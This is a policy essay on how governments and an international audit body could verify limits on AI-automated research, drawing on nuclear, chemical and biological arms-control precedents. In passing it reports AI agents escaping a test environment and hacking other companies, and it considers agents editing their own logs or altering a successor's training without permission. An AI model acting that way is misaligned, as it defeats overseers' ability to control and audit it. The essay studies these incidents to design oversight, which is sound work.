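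The states have gone further. Jonathan Tam's *United States* lists California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Under SB 53, large developers must also normally report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services, summarizing any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These summaries are the closest thing in American law to a report on automated research, but the developer largely decides what to assess.

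According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's law nor New York's requires disclosure specific to automated research. Neither would have forced OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball noted that both laws also lack a mechanism for checking that developers follow their own safety plans. He compared this to making Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors.

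Bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful systems, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would leave participation voluntary. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce official receive incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and deception by a model as incidents, but not a sudden acceleration of research.

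*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and may go ahead without Obernolte. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Democrats' victory in the November midterms improves the chances of such a law.

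But the process is slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no part of the package containing the FRONTIER Act had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Act would give Commerce another 180 days to write its main rules. The original version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a weak federal law could have left the public with less protection than California law already provides. The version Politico described would keep stricter state laws in force.

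Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A laboratory could use an unreleased model in its own research for months, and it is debatable how far the duties apply during that time. None of the duties specifically requires providers to report the share of their research that AI systems lead.

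China's difficulty, as Lee and Hedlin describe it, is that the government has broad powers over technology companies and extensive rules, but no central authority for AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the science ministry and others share oversight. Many of the leading technical experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or internal logs. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, so the government may know more through informal contact than its published rules suggest.

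| Item in a useful report | Who has a legal right to it at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI systems | No authority in the US or EU; some companies publish their own figures |
| Computing for AI-directed experiments | No authority in the US or EU |
| Changes merged without human review | No authority in the US or EU |
| Incidents | California and the European Commission, for the types each law defines; no US federal agency |

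The table for China would probably look much the same. Lee and Hedlin write that the leading companies in both countries do not currently provide the information their governments would need even for the new incident channel.

### RAND's model of restraint

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, gives a reason to close these gaps before a treaty exists. It uses game theory to analyze when rival states could hold back from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each state might prefer that everyone hold back, but none can directly observe whether the others are doing so.

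The game has two stages. In the first, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. In the second, the states play repeated rounds until AGI arrives, and in each round a state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Oversight can expose secrets, but it makes a state's later conduct easier for its rival to verify.

Suppose, for illustration, that cheating is worth 10 points, and that a state that gets caught loses 3 points in every remaining round because its rival starts racing too. With twelve rounds left and a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 × 12 = 18 points, so the state does better by complying. If its industry is opaque and the chance of detection is only 10%, the expected loss falls to 3.6 points and the state does better by cheating. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has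 no reason to trust a promise of restraint, even from a government that means to keep it. RAND's central result is that a state that can't see into its own AI industry can't prove that it is complying.

The same calculation shows why verification deters cheating less as AGI seems closer. With four rounds left and a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is 6 points, less than the 10 points gained by cheating. With three rounds left, even a cheat who is certain to be caught loses only 9 points, so the remaining rounds of punishment can't outweigh the gain.

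Fear of catastrophe partly deters cheating. If the cheating state also risks a disaster in which it would lose 5 points, its net gain falls to 5 and restraint holds with four rounds left. But RAND finds that this fear doesn't deter a state that cheats purely to get to AGI first, so detection is still necessary. It recommends that states agree early on instruments that tie what each state gets after AGI to how it behaved before. For example, a state that cheated might lose its share of the economic benefits. That threat wouldn't weaken as the rounds ran out, although it is hard to see who would enforce it against a state that had just built AGI.

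Restraint can also fail in the first stage. A state that expects its rival to stay opaque has little reason to become transparent itself, so both may stay opaque even if they would prefer verified restraint. What is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome. RAND therefore suggests that a state consider helping its rival build oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms. For the United States, this would be at odds with its effort to cut off China's access to chips.

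The model is simplified in several ways. It has governments choose the level of oversight, while in reality companies lobby against it and legislatures block it. Its three choices don't include sabotage or the theft of a rival's models. The game ends when AGI arrives, although automated research may bring military or economic advantages well before then. A separate RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation as building up over time, which could give rivals more reason to cooperate. Nobody has good values for the chance of detection or the time remaining, so the RAND results indicate the direction of each factor's effect but can't predict whether a particular treaty would hold.

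### Transparency and state capacity

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress examined their case and found good evidence that companies are automating their research. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved on the starting result by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved on it by 23 per cent. The evidence that automation is speeding up AI progress is weaker. Independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

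The institute wants the government to prepare without committing to a slowdown. In its version of pacing, experts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, would draw up guidelines in advance, including required levels of human oversight.

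CAISI would also get a much larger budget, a direct line to a senior official and the power to place its own staff inside frontier companies. American intelligence agencies would watch Chinese laboratories for signs of imminent risk or broken commitments. This arrangement would be close to a national authority, but with few powers to compel.

The institute recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. But it opposes legal mandates for figures on the automation itself and asks companies to publish them voluntarily. A treaty would need those figures to be mandatory, because a company could stop publishing them in the quarter when they became alarming, and a rival state would have no reason to rely on them. The institute argues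 that the commercial and geopolitical concerns about publication are manageable. If so, companies should be able to send the same figures in confidence to CAISI, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

Some of the monitoring might be unnecessary if the AI agents themselves followed the rules. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper, proposes agents that follow instructions except when doing so would violate a particular treaty. States would negotiate the text, and developers would design the agents to interpret it and refuse forbidden tasks. The paper mentions limits on "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research" as a possible term of such a treaty.

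In the running example, the agent would check its 20 per cent saving against the treaty and refuse to merge the change if the method wasn't on the approved list. Inspectors would then have less need to read the company's private data. This could ease one of the main political obstacles to an agreement, which is that monitoring for compliance tends to expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

The proposal fits research limits imperfectly. It concentrates on agents that states deploy and sets aside those of private companies, which do most frontier AI research. The agent would also have to decide whether a saving is "dramatic", and human inspectors could easily disagree about that. The paper discusses using the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties or setting up special bodies to settle disputes, but a tribunal would be too slow for an agent that merges hundreds of changes a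 day.

A state or company that wanted to cheat could use an agent that wasn't designed to follow the treaty. Someone would therefore have to verify which agents a laboratory was running and whether anyone had altered them, so much of the monitoring would still be needed. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July, so a developer's assurance that its agents will obey a treaty is weak evidence without independent tests. Treaty-following agents could reduce accidental violations by honest developers, but they are a poor safeguard against deliberate violations.

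### Capture and the surveillance of researchers

A national authority would depend heavily on the companies it monitors, because they employ most of the people who understand the technology and hold most of the data. That dependence could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The risk is already visible in the drafting of legislation. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, and would bar every federal agency except Commerce from trying to suspend a model. Legislators should hear from companies because they need their knowledge, but it would be hard to convince a rival state that an authority is a credible monitor if the companies wrote its powers.

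A case from export control suggests how regulatory capture could look. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the report doesn't prove otherwise. Still, the main bills would put Commerce in charge of monitoring AI developers.

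Ball would rely on private auditors under public oversight, as in finance, because he doubts that officials could write good technical standards. He estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1 per cent of a public company's revenue. But auditors can be captured too if the companies choose and pay them. Lee and Hedlin would have an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, and the agency is the safer choice. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors remain independent.

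The opposite danger is an authority with too much power over individuals. To verify research bans, the MIRI draft suggests interviewing researchers and monitoring their employment and whereabouts. This would apply to people who used to work on restricted topics and those who now work in "adjacent areas". David Luan, when he led Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. A government could keep track of that many people, but "adjacent areas" could cover many thousands, including academics who study efficient training. The number could also grow as AI agents get better at research, because people will need less expertise to direct them.

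Monitoring inside companies could be just as intrusive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors read-only access to a laboratory's internal logs and communications, and having AI agents search them for violations. Employees' messages also contain complaints about managers, medical news and opinions of the government. A government that punishes dissent could use the same system to identify critics, and researchers who feared this would move their conversations elsewhere. The authority could get most of what it needs from experiment logs and changes to training code, and ask a judge for access to messages when those records point to a violation.

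Tracking where researchers live and work is harder to justify, particularly for those who have left the field. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners had a similar worry about weapons scientists who had lost their incomes. The International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of the American Nunn-Lugar programme, paid them to do civilian research.

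## Joining national monitoring to an international audit body

A government that distrusts a rival will also distrust the agency that monitors the rival's companies, so the audit body has to check national authorities as well as developers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. This applies to states as much as to companies. Researchers have written little about how national and international monitoring would fit together. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement for AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other's domestic enforcement works. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have answered the same question in four different ways.

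### Nuclear safeguards

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material accounts that member states keep. The operator of a nuclear plant measures its uranium and plutonium and reports the amounts to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the operator's records with the state's reports and measure some of the material themselves. To hide a theft, the operator and the state would have to falsify their records consistently, and the material that inspectors measure would have to match those records.

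The accounting is a simple balance. A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180 should hold 520 at the end. If inspectors find only 510, ten kilograms are missing, and the IAEA treats eight as enough for a bomb. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the tools that back up this accounting, including remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

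Inspectors who check only what a state declares can miss a secret weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered one there, some of it at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which most states have since accepted. It requires a state to describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when the research involves no nuclear material. This is probably the closest precedent for declaring AI research, but a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report the most sensitive kinds of research if it neither funds nor controls them. An AI treaty with the same wording would excuse the private laboratories that matter most.

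The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which of their civilian plants the IAEA may inspect. The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* doubts that Chinese regulators are independent enough to enforce a treaty, but it suggests that the IAEA's work with two Chinese nuclear agencies could be a useful precedent. That precedent is limited, because Beijing's cooperation at plants it offered for inspection is weak evidence that it would admit inspectors to a laboratory it would rather keep closed.

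### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also relies on national authorities to collect declarations, but its members, including the great powers, accept the same routine inspections of their chemical industries. Those industries have valuable secrets, so the OPCW has had to find ways to inspect plants without exposing them. A company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their instruments to compare it only with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so that an unpatented drug made at the same plant isn't displayed.

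Inspectors must finish a factual report within ten days of the visit. The inspected state can attach written comments but can't remove findings.

National law can weaken the inspections a treaty provides for. The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. An equivalent law on AI could let a president refuse an inspection of a laboratory just when a rival most wanted one. Governments would have to read each other's implementing laws before they relied on the treaty.

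The OPCW also has no direct authority over companies. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI could make chemical weapons easier to design. But Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its tests of what a model can do. An AI audit body would likewise depend on its members' laws to get such tests from companies.

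### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies mainly on a network of 337 facilities, which includes seismometers, underwater microphones and detectors for radioactive particles. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes on both the raw data and its own analysis to every member. A small country with a few good seismologists can therefore check American or Russian claims. The centre estimates where an event took place and how large it was, but it doesn't accuse anyone, and governments decide for themselves whether the event was a nuclear test.

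The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Its weakness is that each host country operates the stations on its own soil. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test range, several Russian stations stopped sending data. Russia said that sending it was voluntary because the treaty had not entered into force. It still hasn't, because several states whose ratification is required, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. On-site inspections can't begin until it does. The sensors work anyway, which suggests that states can build shared monitoring before they agree on binding rules.

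### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a class of weapons but has no audit body. Members exchange annual reports that nobody checks. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

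From 1995, negotiators in Geneva drafted a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have created a small organisation to receive declarations, visit laboratories and investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that visits wouldn't catch violators, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and violators could clean it before inspectors arrived. They also feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of drug companies and of the American biodefence programme. Supporters thought an imperfect right to investigate was better than none. But the negotiations required consensus, and they collapsed at the end of the year when the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

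A working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention began meeting in 2023. In December 2024 it failed to reach consensus on a package of measures, and verification remained one of the hardest subjects. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The convention still has no inspectors, and its next review conference is due by 2027.

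### What carries over to research and code

Monitoring AI research is more like monitoring biology than monitoring nuclear material, because someone can copy a training method without leaving the gap in the accounts that stolen plutonium would. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of these innovations with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s (a common type of AI chip). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

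Inspectors would have a better chance later in the process, when a developer has to test promising ideas with much more computing because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thinks that with some preparation the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. That may be true of large training runs, but it is much less convincing for an idea that one person and an AI agent can test on eight chips.

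Several features of the older treaties would still work. The IAEA compares an operator's records with the state's report, a method that suits software well because a developer's code repository keeps a detailed history. The Additional Protocol shows that states can agree to declare research. Scher describes a proposal that is a possible counterpart to the OPCW's restricted instruments. An AI system would read a developer's code and report to inspectors only what bears on compliance. It might report that a file contains a new training algorithm without revealing the algorithm. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system read all the relevant code and that nobody had tampered with it.

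The American objections of 2001 would also come up again, since AI companies have secrets worth far more than most drug companies' and the same code can serve legal and illegal purposes. Negotiators would need an answer before the last month of talks. The best one is probably that frontier AI work is concentrated in a few large organisations that keep extensive logs, while a biological weapons programme can be hidden in almost any well-equipped laboratory. This answer would not cover AI laboratories that are kept secret rather than declared.

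### The two versions of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft exists in two versions that divide power differently. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website creates an International Superintelligence Agency. All members vote at its annual conference. Its 15-member council gives permanent seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and two-year seats to ten elected states, with a fair geographical spread. Each council member has one vote, and none has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, so eight members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese laboratory even if both countries voted against it.

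In the version Scher and colleagues published as a paper, the council starts with only the United States and China, which decide by consensus and can each veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates the work. Each also checks the other by its own means, including its intelligence services. Medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. This rule applies in every member state, so a laboratory in Toronto would need both approvals, although Canada would have no vote on the rules.

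Having the United States and China inspect each other would require less trust from the two countries whose participation matters most. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would report to Washington, which wouldn't have to trust an international official. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a successful precedent in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a data centre couldn't rely on watching the gate, though, because a training method can leave without passing through it. Other states would also have to rely on two rivals that might both prefer to overlook a violation. An international agency's findings would be more credible to those states and harder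 for the accused government to dismiss as a hostile act.

Two countries can usually act faster than fifteen if they agree, but the paper version has no way to break a deadlock when they don't. Either inspector can hold up a lawful training run, so each government can delay its rival's companies. If Article III's consensus rule applies to challenge inspections, the United States or China could also block an inspection of its own laboratory. The website version is better at settling disputes because the council votes if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours on an urgent change to the definition of restricted research. If only the minimum of ten members are present and all of them vote, six votes would be enough to keep the change in force.

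The website version is clearly fairer, because smaller states get votes, elected seats and a share of the costs based on the UN's scale. In the paper version, the council's members pay the regular budget and can invite other states to join a discussion. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where the most advanced AI is developed, and they expect the council to grow. They also address Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but couldn't easily join such a treaty, a problem that would be awkward for a UN-style agency. They suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

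A treaty can combine inspections between rival states with audits by an international body. Since 1991, Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have inspected each other's plants through a joint agency, and the IAEA inspects the same plants. The United States and China could likewise exchange inspectors while an international agency received the same records and published its own conclusions. They might accept this more readily than an agency that could outvote them, and other states would get an independent opinion. However, neither Argentina nor Brazil was a superpower, and both were turning away from nuclear weapons when they made the arrangement.

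*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause a model's development if its risks are unacceptable. Several countries already have such institutes, so the network could start sooner than a new agency. But most of the institutes have little power in their own countries. The review also quotes the British institute's warning that its tests can't certify a system as safe, which makes them a weak basis for ordering a foreign company to stop.

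### A monitoring network with inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues developed their own design at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre after a two-day research event in April 2026. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. These organisations were also eight to nine times as likely as states to use remote monitoring.

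From this they conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs a new organisation. It would deal with industry much as the OPCW does, but with a permanent monitoring network like the test-ban treaty's. The network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and the use of AI through cloud services, along with any that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when something unusual appeared or a member asked. Some anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse a powerful neighbour.

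The figures describe what past negotiators chose but don't show that those choices worked. Even among multilateral treaties, more than half of the cases didn't use an organisation's own inspectors. The database better supports another suggestion, that a multilateral AI treaty could ban concealment and interference with other states' satellites and similar intelligence tools. All seven concealment bans and all ten interference bans in the database appear in bilateral treaties. Including both in an AI treaty would let states with good intelligence services check the audit body's work.

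The network would help detect a large secret training run but would do little to detect research. At 700 watts per chip, the 2,000 chip-hours of trials behind the 20 per cent saving would use 1,400 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an average American home uses in seven weeks and too little for anyone monitoring the power grid to notice. The automatic triggers could also produce many false alarms. If the network watched 1,000 data centres and each set off one false alarm every two years, inspectors would face about ten a week. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to work out how sensitive the triggers should be. They also warn that inspection rules would need constant revision because AI changes every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 have largely lasted.

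### The US-China paper

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, researchers from China and several Western countries published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, through the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that arranges dialogue on AI risks. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start from the claims to be checked and don't propose an organisation. They argue that governments have to turn broad goals into concrete statements that someone can verify. For example, the goal that "people remain in control of AI research" could become the claim that "no agent merged a change to training code between July and September without human approval", which an inspector could find to be false.

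They distinguish verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and regard the three as complementary. For the claim about July to September, oversight could mean an auditor who reads the records and interviews engineers. A proof could be a cryptographic record showing that each change carried a valid approval. Infrastructure could mean chips or data centres that log which jobs they ran. None would be enough alone. The cryptographic record, for example, would show the engineer's one-minute approval as valid, just as it would a careful one.

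Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms are at different stages of development, and that the two countries would need more research, testing and talks with officials and companies to find arrangements both accept. They want verification technology that both sides trust, so both would probably have to help develop and test it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that two of them worked on, identified verification as a suitable subject for joint research between rivals. Such research would commit neither government to a limit, so it could begin under the current dialogue.

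Checking only a narrow claim also protects secrets. Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* uses the term "structured transparency" for sharing just enough to check a particular claim while the developer keeps its weights and data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly describes the ideal as proof that a rival is following the rules, without exposing either side's most important secrets. This approach works well for counting approvals but less well for deciding whether a new method is "dramatically" more efficient, because an inspector may have to understand the method to judge that.

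### One declaration from start to finish

Suppose a treaty combined the best of these arrangements and required an American developer to declare its automated research every three months. In one quarter, its engineers approve 900 changes that AI agents made to training code, including the 20 per cent saving, which one engineer approved after a minute.

In its declaration, the developer reports the number of changes, the share its reviewers rejected and the amount of computing the agents used. For any change that cuts training costs by more than 5 per cent, it also reports the size of the saving and the time spent on review. The code and detailed logs stay with the developer, but on the same day it sends the audit body a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the files. If anyone later alters any entry, the fingerprint will no longer match.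 The developer has to add a long random number to the files before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short entry and test the guess against the fingerprint.

Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, supports this kind of arrangement. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that developers should not be the only ones to hold the records of what their models do, and that cryptography can prove an event took place without revealing a model's weights or data. But a cryptographic fingerprint shows only that nobody changed the logs after the developer sent the fingerprint, so a developer that falsified the logs beforehand would still pass the check.

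The declaration goes next to the national authority, which can read the code, question the engineer and order a correction. The authority should have to keep the original figure beside the corrected one, because otherwise it could quietly improve the numbers of a company its government wanted to protect. It can replace employees' names with codes and add its own comments before it forwards the declaration.

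The authority would need new powers at this point in both countries. American federal law gives it no right to these records. In China, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but the rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so a laboratory that kept a model for its own research might not be covered. China's latest safety framework names self-improvement as a risk, but it is only guidance. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), note that China's Cyberspace Administration has begun to require that models be traceable, which could eventually provide some of the records.

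The audit body then chooses which changes to examine, because the developer or its government could leave out embarrassing ones. Suppose inspectors pick 50 of the 900 at random. If reviewers had failed to understand 5 per cent of the changes, the inspectors would have a better than 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those. But they would have only a one in 18 chance of picking the change that produced the 20 per cent saving. They should therefore examine every change with a large declared effect and sample the rest at random.

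Scher and colleagues' rules for inspecting training runs would suit this visit. Inspectors see data under supervision, the developer logs what they open, and they may not remove any storage device. If the state refuses adequate access, the technical body can refuse permission for the run. The audit body could not withhold permission for research that has already taken place, so it would have to record the state's refusal as a finding.

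The hardest decision is what the rival government may see. The IAEA keeps states' detailed declarations confidential and gives other governments its conclusions. OPCW members can obtain one another's declarations, subject to confidentiality rules, and the test-ban centre shares everything. In the paper version of the MIRI draft, the technical body shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China. Sharing information about research in this way could be risky, because a description of a cheaper training method lets its reader train a model more cheaply, whereas the test-ban centre's seismic recordings don't help anyone build a bomb.

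The IAEA's rule therefore seems the best starting point for methods, and the OPCW's rule the best one for totals. Beijing would see how many changes the American developer had made, how large their effects were and how long people had spent reviewing them. Only the inspectors would see the code, so Beijing would have to trust them, and Washington would worry that one of them worked for Beijing. The IAEA lets a state reject individual inspectors, which eases Washington's worry, but a state could misuse that right to delay a visit.

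In this case the engineer can't explain the 20 per cent change, and the inspectors conclude that nobody really reviewed it. The inspectors send a draft report to the developer and the national authority, which have a fixed time to correct errors and mark trade secrets. As at the OPCW, the final report includes their objections. The audit body then publishes a short finding that one of the sampled changes lacked effective human review, without describing the method. It should also be able to publish that it could not reach a conclusion, because otherwise a government could obstruct an inspection and then point out that the inspectors had found nothing wrong.

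| Stage | Who sees the code | Who may alter the record | Who may question it | What someone may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's declaration | Developer | Developer, until it sends the fingerprint | National authority | Code and detailed logs, which stay on site |
| National report | Developer and national authority | National authority, if it keeps the original figures | Audit body | Employees' names |
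| Audit body's check | The above and the inspectors, on site | Nobody; inspectors add notes | Developer and national authority | Code, from all other governments |
| Published finding | No new readers | Audit body, to correct errors | Any member state | Trade secrets, with each omission marked |

The MIRI paper's version would also add a veto over the technical body's decisions. Article III doesn't specify whether a finding counts as a decision. If it does, Washington could suppress this finding. A treaty should state that the council may debate a finding and decide how to respond, but may not stop its publication.

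Some incidents would have to be reported sooner than the next quarterly declaration. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and began attacking computers in another, the second country's government would need to know within hours. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents at home and then agree on the threshold for telling each other. He suggested an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country as one likely trigger. For self-modifying AI code, an equivalent trigger might be an agent that had altered its successor's training without permission. The developer could report this to the national authority and the audit body at the same time, so that an embarrassed government could not delay the report.

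## Auditing a developer's code, experiments and staff

Once the audit body has a developer's declaration and the fingerprint of its logs, inspectors have to go to the laboratory and find out whether the declaration is true. Nobody has yet audited an AI developer under a treaty, but the work would probably run in this order:

1. Fix the claims to check, and the period, sites and teams they cover.
2. Secure the records.
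3. Match code changes with experiment logs and with the computing that the experiments used.
4. Choose a sample of changes and read them.
5. Compare the code behind each training run with the list of approved methods.
6. Interview staff.
7. Write a full report for the audit body and a shorter one for the public.

The closest real example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company with access to its internal data. They measured the speed of research and had no rule to enforce, so their work is a better guide to access, interviews and publication than to finding violations.

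### Claims and records

An inspector needs claims that could turn out to be false. For this reason Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. The objection is strong against a claim such as "this model is safe". But many of the claims in a research treaty, such as the number of changes merged without approval, would be closer to bookkeeping, and inspectors could test them without a theory of AI behaviour.

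As in nuclear safeguards, auditors should compare records from several sources, including the code repository, the software that assigns jobs to chips, the cloud provider's bills and the payroll. On the first day of an audit, the developer would have to switch off automatic deletion and make read-only copies of these records, which would stay on site.

Even an honest developer's records can be incomplete or inaccurate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were acting outside the environment the company had built for them. An agent that leaves its permitted environment may also leave the part of the system that records its actions, and an agent with permission to edit logs could change them. Inspectors should therefore check that agents cannot write to the logs of their own actions, and compare those logs with outside records, such as the server logs of a company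 the agents attacked.

The volume of records is another problem. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the July incident had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An audit could still use AI agents to point inspectors to suspicious passages, but a person should read each passage before it supports a finding.

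Inspectors also should not accept a developer's list of incidents as complete. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is only an allegation, and the number depends heavily on what counts as an incident. An auditor would want the raw alerts in order to count incidents by the treaty's definition.

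### Matching changes with experiments and computing

For the 20 per cent saving in the running example, the repository shows when the engineer approved the change. The experiment log should show the agent's trials before that time, and the job records should show that the trials used about 2,000 chip-hours. If the trials are missing from the log, the agent may have tested the change on undeclared chips. If the trials are logged but the change was never added to the repository, the developer may be keeping the method for a secret training run.

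Inspectors can then account for the chip-hours used over the whole quarter. A research cluster of 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose the job records account for 38 million, and idle time and repairs for another 4 million. The remaining 1.2 million would be enough for 600 sets of trials as large as the agent's. This method can expose a large training run missing from the records, but it is poor at detecting small experiments. It also depends on accurate job records, which inspectors could check by rerunning some of the declared jobs on hardware they trust.

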